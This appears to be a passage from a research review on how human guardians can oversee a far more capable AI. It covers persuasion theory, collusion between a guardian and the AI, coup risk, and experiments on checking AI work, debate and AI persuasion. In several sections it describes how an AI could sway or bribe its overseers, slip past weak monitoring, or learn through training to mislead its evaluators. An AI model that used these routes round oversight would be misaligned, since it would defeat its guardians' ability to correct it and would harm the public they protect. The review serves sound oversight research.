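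In one example, three voters decide by majority on a project that will benefit one of them and harm the other two, and each is equally likely to benefit. The winner gains 1.1 and each loser loses 1, so without more information every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. A politician who wants the project to pass can design a test that gives the voters more information. If the test revealed the winner, the two losers would vote no, so the politician designs one that truthfully identifies one of the losers. The other two voters then have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. The project always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average.

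One person deciding alone would be harder to sway. The politician's best test would recommend the project whenever that voter is the winner, and also in as many losing cases as the voter would tolerate. With these payoffs, the voter approves 70% of the time and breaks even on average. Under a unanimity rule, the project never passes, because each of the three would have to believe they had at least a 48% chance of being the winner, and no honest test could convince all three of that at once.

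Alonso and Câmara prove that, on average, the politician's test never leaves any voter worse off if approval must be unanimous. Under a simple majority, the test never makes most voters better off and may harm them, even if they would all agree once they knew the facts. Requiring unanimity can lead voters to reject too much, but it forces the politician to supply better evidence. Voters all prefer it to any weaker rule if they would agree once they knew the facts and they rank the possible facts in the same order from best to worst.

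A board might instead promise to reject any proposal that comes without a complete test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters could keep such a promise. If a test produced strong but incomplete results, a majority would rather approve the proposal than keep the promise, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the test was inadequate. A board can more easily write a voting threshold into its rules and keep to it.

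### Private advice to each member

A sender can do even more by advising members privately. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) models a sender who can make each voter's evidence depend on how the project would affect all the voters. If approval requires less than unanimity, the sender can make approval practically certain.

The method exploits the reasoning of a careful voter, who asks what is likely to be true when the other votes leave the result undecided, since only then does their own vote matter. Suppose a board has two members and one approval is enough to pass a project. The sender nearly always advises both members to approve, whether the project is good or bad. Very occasionally it advises only one to approve, mostly when the project is good for both. A member advised to approve knows that their vote matters only if the other was advised to reject.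 Since that usually means the project is good, the member approves. Almost every bad project therefore passes, even though both members reason correctly.

The proof shows that careful reasoning isn't enough to protect a board, though it doesn't predict what a real board would do, because few people would reason this way. Bardhi and Guo find that restricting the evidence is a better defence. If each voter receives evidence only about the part of the project that affects them, the sender can no longer guarantee approval, and under any rule short of unanimity every voter is better off. An AI's developer could apply this by giving each board member one area to judge, such as computer security or public health, and evidence about that area only.

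Under unanimity, adding voters never helps the sender in their model, but it may not make persuasion any harder. If the project is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, the board is exactly as hard to persuade as its most demanding member alone.

### When members rely on each other

Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, found that a second person with a veto can make approval easier, because a sponsor can win over one member and the others follow. This persuasion cascade depends on evidence taking time and effort to study.

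In the working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), some doubtful members are willing to study the evidence and others are too doubtful to bother. Suppose a good project is worth 1 to a member, a bad one is worth −1, and studying the evidence lowers the member's payoff by 0.2. A cautious member who sees a 30% chance of benefiting will study the evidence, because the expected gain of 0.3 is more than 0.2. A sceptic who sees a 19% chance votes no without studying it.

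Suppose the two sit on a board where both must approve, and anything good for the sceptic is also good for the cautious member. If the cautious member studies the evidence and approves, the sceptic's estimated chance of benefiting rises from 19% to 63% (19 divided by 30). The sceptic then approves without reading anything. If half of all candidates are cautious and half are sceptics, and all cautious members benefit from the same projects, one person chosen at random approves 15% of projects on average, while two approve 22.5%, even though either could veto.

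Bardhi and Guo trace the disagreement between the two models to the cost of investigation, which is zero in theirs. Checking the work of a highly capable AI would be slow and difficult, so Caillaud and Tirole's assumption that investigation is costly is probably more realistic for a guardian's board. Easier approval isn't always bad, since in this example somebody has studied every project that passes.

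Relying on other members' checks becomes more dangerous when members don't know who has checked. Take two cautious members with identical interests. For each project, the sponsor secretly chooses at random whether to show the evidence to the first member (about 36% of the time), the second (36%) or neither (27%). A member who doesn't see it has to guess whether the other did, and at these odds is just willing to approve. Approvals rise from 30% to 49%, and 27% of all projects pass without anyone having studied them. The sponsor's strategy fails if the members talk before they vote and discover that neither has looked, as Caillaud and Tirole point out. A board could protect itself with little effort by recording who checked what.

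The two models also have different implications for whom to appoint. Under unanimity, Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor does better with like-minded members, because one member's approval helps persuade the rest. If the members' interests are unrelated, no cascade can start and the sponsor has to convince each of them separately. Under majority voting, Alonso and Câmara's politician does better when members disagree, because the politician can appeal to a different majority each time. A diverse board therefore protects better with a high voting threshold than with a bare majority.

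All these senders work under limits that might not apply to a superhuman AI. They can't forge the results of a test, and the voters draw the right conclusions from what they see. An AI that could also falsify records or exploit errors in human reasoning would do at least as well. But the voters in these models get all their information from the sender, while a real board could hire its own investigators.

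### The guardian who takes the AI's side

The arguments so far assume that the overseers are honest. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) examines what happens when a supervisor can gain by siding with the supervised. In the model, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, wants a worker to make an effort but cannot tell whether good results come from hard work or easy conditions. The principal hires a supervisor who can sometimes find out. If conditions were easy and the worker did little, the worker gains by paying the supervisor to claim to have found nothing.

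The principal can stop the worker from bribing the supervisor to hide evidence by rewarding the supervisor for reporting it. If exposure would cost the worker 100, the worker has no reason to pay a bribe of more than 100, so a reward of at least 100 is enough. But rewards are expensive, and Tirole argues that collusion between supervisor and worker can greatly reduce both communication within the organisation and the effort put into supervision.

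*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor for a false report from paying the supervisor not to monitor in the first place. The second would be harder to prove against a guardian, because there would be no false report. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) models a supervisor who monitors effort, and shows that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. Others cannot verify a guardian's own assurance that an AI is behaving well.

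With an AI, the public is the principal, the guardian is the supervisor and the AI is the worker. A very capable AI could offer its guardian investment advice, political influence or success at work, and no public salary could reliably match the value of that help. A guardian might accept it without thinking of it as a bribe.

If the AI is obedient, no bribe is needed. The guardian can order it to help with a crime, and it won't ask for a share or report the plan to the police. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme case, warning that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal only to that leader. Making the AI more obedient would then increase the danger, because the guardian's character would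 be the main safeguard.

Dividing the guardian's powers among several people reduces the risk of abuse only if they are divided in the right way. Suppose one candidate in twenty is disloyal and would abuse control of the AI. A lone guardian then has a 5% chance of being disloyal. If any of seven people can command the AI alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 30%. If the AI carries out a major order only when two people agree, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.25%, provided their loyalties are independent. Their loyalties would hardly be independent if the same chief executive chose both people and could dismiss them.

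The power to stop the AI needs a different arrangement. One person who can shut it down without permission is useful when everyone else has failed to notice a danger or has joined a conspiracy. That person could also threaten a shutdown to extract favours, but an unnecessary shutdown usually does less damage than a seizure of power. A reasonable design would therefore require several people to agree before the AI takes a major action or gains new powers, but let one or a few of them stop it. The system itself would have to enforce these rules, because a disloyal guardian with sole technical access could ignore written ones.

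### Checks that fail together

A wide capability gap might defeat even well-designed separate checks. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks what happens to ordinary forms of accountability when that assumption is false.

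On this view, accountability has three parts. Transparency means that others can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means that it has to justify its decisions to somebody. Sanctions are the consequences if it performs badly. A central bank publishes minutes, testifies to legislators and can lose its leaders through the appointments process. If its minutes are obscure, legislators can still question its governor or refuse a reappointment, so weakness in one part doesn't weaken the others.

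Rost argues that this independence disappears when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, because all three parts weaken when the overseers can't evaluate the AI. They could read its reasoning but not follow it. They could demand a justification but couldn't tell a good one from a bad one. They could threaten sanctions, but they wouldn't know when to impose them, and the AI might find a way around them.

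Part of this conclusion follows from Rost's definitions. He calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual checks, so a radical gap weakens those checks by definition. Whether all three weaken at the same size of gap remains an open question.

Sanctions that apply by default can work even if the supervisors understand little. An AI's permission to operate could expire every six months unless a board renewed it, much as a Roman dictator's term expired after six months in one of Rost's examples. The permission would lapse without anyone having to detect a fault. The board would still need grounds for renewing it, and would come under pressure to renew if the AI was useful. Rost notes that emergency powers have often outlasted their limits.

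Overseers can also judge some results without following the reasoning behind them. Patients, for example, can tell whether a treatment relieved their pain without knowing how it works. Rost suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can assess outcomes like this, but he acknowledges that a far more capable AI could anticipate and influence the measures its overseers use. Judging by outcomes also fails when the first bad one would be irreversible. Rost's argument is therefore strongest for harm that is hidden, delayed or permanent, and weaker for repeated tasks with results people can see.

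Rost's main case also differs from guardianship in that it involves a single AI with public authority over a limited field, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes that this AI at least tries to do its job, and much of his analysis concerns whether it could govern legitimately. A guardian's AI need not hold any authority, and people could refuse its advice. The argument about accountability still applies, because a guardian who can't evaluate the advice has no good basis for refusing it. Without Rost's assumption that the AI tries to do its job, the guardian is in a worse position than the one he describes.

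### Several AIs that check one another

One reply to Rost is that several highly capable AIs with different goals could check one another. He accepts that this might change his conclusions about domination and about relying on a single system, but he doesn't work out how it would work in practice.

A human can act on a disagreement among AI reviewers without understanding it. Suppose that three AIs review every major plan, and the guardian halts any plan that at least one of them objects to. If each reviewer independently fails to report a dangerous plan 10% of the time, all three fail once in a thousand cases. The guardian needs no expertise to follow this rule, so the check would still work after the loss of understanding that Rost describes. Nested oversight also relies on AI checkers, but each of them depends on the step before it, whereas this rule needs only one honest reviewer.

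As with human boards, this arithmetic holds only if the reviewers fail independently. Three copies of one model would probably miss many of the same things, and models from different companies may share training data and methods. If all three reviewers always failed on the same plans, they would miss 10% of the dangerous ones, a hundred times the 0.1% that independent reviewers would miss. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, although they also differ notably. Reviewers made safe by similar techniques could therefore fail together.

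Reviewers might also cooperate with the AI they review, which the theorems on debate assume won't happen. Developers can train reviewers to find faults, much as Tirole proposes rewarding a supervisor for evidence. But somebody must decide whether a reported fault is real. If the developers reward every objection, the reviewers will object to everything, and the guardian will either halt all the AI's work or start to overrule them. To overrule them wisely, the guardian would have to judge which AI is right, unless the reviewer can reduce its objection to a point that a person can check.

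## Experiments on people checking AI work

In the theorems on debate, the human judge only has to check one step correctly. In experiments, people often fail at such checks even when they have the knowledge and tools to succeed. None of the AI systems in these experiments was better than people at everything. A guardian facing a wider capability gap would probably do worse, although an experienced professional with plenty of time might do better than the usual paid participants.

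### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic tests but broke a less obvious requirement. On the other two it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

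Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, in which the agent had to total a customer's charges and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, yet a quarter of attempts still missed the defect.

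Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect.

Participants were poor judges of how well they had checked the code. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first three tasks was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

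Behaviour could mislead too. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects in their first three tasks and their last three.

| What participants did | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
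| Fixed it, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in about a third of cases it was too general to help. Some people reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. A log of a guardian's activity could therefore show regular checks while most of the faults went undetected. To find out whether a guardian was effective, somebody would have to plant faults and count how many it caught.

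Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. This suggests that a guardian needs to know the subject the AI is working on, and that familiarity with AI tools doesn't replace that knowledge.

### Reviewing an agent's records

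A guardian would often review work an agent has already finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this kind of review in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps, with explanations and screenshots.

In the first experiment, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed this but did not work out the right answer. On another task, one participant read in the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Reading such a record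 is a weak form of monitoring because the AI writes the record itself.

The second experiment compared ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the format may not explain the whole difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Presumably, a more capable AI could easily make its process look reasonable.

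For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the standard record. The effect size in the table, Hedges' g, is the difference measured in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Standard record | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
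| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With so few participants, the intervals are wide, and only the one for misplaced confidence excludes zero, barely. One possible cause of this misplaced confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even if it had not been met. An interface that makes review quicker could therefore leave a guardian more confident when they miss errors.

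### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A guardian who knows that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they know it is right most of the time.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

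Someone who accepts every answer scores 75%, the same as the AI, but catches no errors, so a supervisor can score lower than the AI without having failed. Participants gave the right answer to 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. A guardian might accept losing those right answers if the errors were dangerous enough.

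But the 38% figure overstates how well people checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the participant chose the right answer by accident, already knew it, got outside help or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. People therefore caught about one error in five by actually checking.

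Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive AI. The AI in their experiments was not trying to deceive anyone, and in the coding study the researchers had planted the defects. These results show how people handle an AI's mistakes and may overstate how well people would handle an AI that hid its faults.

The second experiment gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers were right about 74% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

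Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than the main control group's, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer first may have moved people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. The group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so this is only weak evidence. If the explanation is right, a skilled guardian should investigate a question before reading the AI's conclusion.

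A guardian who has to decide whether a powerful AI shares human goals will usually know already that the AI claims to share them. Recchia and colleagues point out that knowing this conclusion could bias the guardian before any checking begins.

### Sandwiching

To test how well people supervise an AI that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows more than the AI. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement, now called sandwiching, in which ordinary people supervise an AI more capable than they are, and specialists more capable than the AI judge how well the supervision worked.

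*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, which participants had only a limited time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and also better than people without it.

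Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and offered a less hopeful explanation for this encouraging result. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and accepted the AI's answer when they didn't. That strategy combines two sources of knowledge without requiring anyone to detect an error. It adds less as the AI's knowledge covers more of what people know, and would add nothing if it covered everything the AI's guardian knew.

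Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which fits this explanation. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The analysis measured how well people and AI performed together, so it doesn't rule out that a person could prevent a rare disaster while lowering average performance.

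All these experiments need an answer key. No specialist would know enough to write one for a superhuman AI's work, so nobody could measure how often its guardian was right. Needing a key also limits researchers to questions with definite answers, such as whether a program handles refunds correctly, which leaves out much of what a guardian has to judge.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the human decides whether to believe it. Half the time, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer to defend, and those sessions are the closest these experiments come to a deceptive AI.

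The first tests, in 2022, found that short debates didn't help. Michael and colleagues then reported a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered questions about a story that they couldn't read in full, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy with one human adviser. With AI systems, they were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations as the human ones, and about a third of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, so their result may reflect the weaknesses of AI debaters in 2023 more than those of debate itself.

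In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that AI judges made more accurate decisions as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate ones as single advisers did. The extra persuasiveness helped advisers defending a wrong answer more than those defending a right one. If human judges react in the same way, a guardian who relies on one AI adviser will be at greater risk of error as that adviser becomes more persuasive.

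Researchers have since repeated the comparison with human judges and stronger models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and asked 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to decide whether claims about the disease were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and asked 507 people to judge statements about little-known developments in science and technology.

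| Debaters or adviser | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 84% | 74% |
| AI, 2023 | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The questions and judges differed, so the falling figures don't show that debate gets worse with stronger models. Debate beat the single adviser by about nine or ten percentage points in every comparison except the one with AI debaters in 2023.

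Much of debate's advantage in the COVID-19 experiment came from stopping advisers from talking judges out of correct answers. When a single adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had started with the true one, the judge changed sides about half the time. After a debate, judges were also better at knowing when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The single-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

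With Claude Opus 4.5, debate helped judges less than the rise in their accuracy suggests. They were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant increase. But they started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, and they finished less than eight points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. When other judges read a debate and then answered a related question, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. Requiring an AI to pass such a judge before it could be used would provide little supervision.

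Confidence was more useful here than in the coding study. Of the judges who had read a debate on the same question, 61.3% were right, as were 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A guardian could use debate to settle the cases where they felt confident afterwards and send the rest for further review, though about a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

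Nested oversight would rely on AI judges instead of human ones, which some recent work has studied, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). When Carro and colleagues replaced their human judges with AI models, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. So a chain of oversight that works with one model as a judge might fail with another.

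### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, particularly in aviation, nuclear power and industry. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that once a machine takes over the routine work, the people who must step in when it fails no longer get the practice that would prepare them to do so. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom had already noticed this and said that their coding skills were getting "rusty" because AI now wrote all their code.

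Later research, summarised by Dissanayake and colleagues, found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually reliable. They can also lose track of what it is doing, which makes them slow to understand a problem once they notice it. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. According to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Recchia and colleagues, a heavy mental workload makes this bias worse. A guardian of a fast and capable AI would have reason to worry about all of these problems, because the AI would rarely fail visibly and would produce far more work than one person could follow.

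The coding study offers a small example of vigilance fading. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to make people relax, and a developer who planted obvious faults to keep a guardian alert would have to plant them often.

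Laboratory experiments may understate the problem, because the work people check in them is often faulty. A third of the coding tasks had silent defects, a quarter of the answers in Recchia's experiments were wrong, and single advisers in consultancy defended a false answer about half the time. A guardian might approve thousands of sound actions before meeting a harmful one, and by then would have good reason to have stopped looking closely.

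*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of effective human oversight, each more demanding than the last. At the lowest, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, the person detects the AI's errors and decides whether to override it. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The guardian of a superhuman AI could not meet even the lowest level if no human could do the task. The guardian could still stop the AI but not finish its work, so the developer would need a safe way to leave the work unfinished.

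### Training, forced deliberation and second readers

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive training or not, so the evidence on training is indirect. In the coding study, participants saw how their first three programs had performed before they started the last three, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence became no more accurate. In Recchia's first experiment, everyone received advice on how to question the AI, such as asking for specific facts before an answer, and they still scored below the AI.

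Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to form their own view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these measures, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance on AI. Recchia and colleagues tried a similar measure in their first experiment, requiring half the participants to read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did seem to help when the AI was wrong, which is when a guardian most needs help. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so someone should repeat it before a guardian relies on it.

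Other remedies had less effect. In Recchia's second experiment, half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by the AI they were checking. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. Money made little difference either. Offering a £6 bonus had no detectable effect in the first experiment, and freelancers in the second who earned $15 for each right answer scored about the same as those who didn't.

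Adding a second reader is a more promising remedy, but how much it helps depends on the fault. Suppose two people check the same code independently, each with the success rate of participants in the coding study. At least one of them would find the defect 94% of the time on the task where 75% of attempts succeeded, but only 15% of the time on the task where 8% succeeded. Manheim and Homewood's distinction between slips and missing knowledge predicts this pattern.

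Carro and colleagues came closest to testing several readers together. When they combined their human judges' post-debate decisions by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, barely better than the 61.3% for individual judges in the same data. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure to 65.3%. Most of the improvement over the judges' initial beliefs therefore came from the debate rather than the vote.

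Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups of two to four people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Results from panels of AI judges suggest why talking might not help. When all three judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge in the minority with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a minority judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. The pattern was reversed on panels made up of different models, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. Human boards may not behave like AI panels, but a board could easily guard against pressure to agree with the majority by having its members record their decisions before discussing them.

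## Experiments on whether AI can manipulate its overseers

In most of the experiments on checking AI work, the AI simply made mistakes. A guardian also has to worry about an AI that tries to change their mind. Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion with members of the public, because it is easy to measure someone's opinion before and after a conversation. An AI can persuade people without manipulating them, by using accurate facts and fair arguments. But an AI that persuades people well could use the same ability to win approval for a harmful plan.

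### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

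The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts competed for cash prizes. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average compared with the control conversation, and the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, 4.1 below the AI's in the same experiment. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

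In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny, so the result doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into a high-stakes or dangerous decision.

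The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A guardian who hired a skilled person to argue against the AI in writing would probably need to hold both sides to the same pace.

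### Persuasion and accuracy

A larger trial a year earlier looked at what makes an AI persuasive and whether its claims are accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

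About 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For example, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions 3.5 points more than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. With that combination, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

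The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A fact-checker would therefore catch some of a persuasive AI's claims without removing much of its influence, because the AI can also mislead by choosing accurate claims selectively. Senders in the economic models of persuasion also mislead voters without forging evidence.

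People are poor at spotting false claims during a conversation. In the 2026 trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

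In both trials the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. An AI might also learn to mislead people without being told to, through a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the AI's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the AI to get high predicted ratings. If people can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, the AI may learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are right.

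*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each one. People approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, but the work was hardly any more accurate. The table shows how often people approved wrong work.

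| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with ratings specific to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so neither group had become lazier.

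Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the model that answered questions received only the beginning of each story, and in about 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The model that scored its answers received none of the story. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of teaching the model to sound convincing.

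They reran only the second of the three settings in the table and didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. The original figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. But the faulty set-up resembles a wide capability gap in that the judge couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The resemblance is limited, because the AI usually couldn't find the right answer either, whereas a superhuman AI often could.

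A separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar trade-off between approval and honesty. After a model was trained on human feedback, the share of its answers with the highest satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of empty or misleading language that the study measured also became more common on one of its benchmarks. A developer who trained an AI on a guardian's ratings of its work could likewise teach the AI to satisfy that particular guardian.

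### How a guardian differs from a stranger

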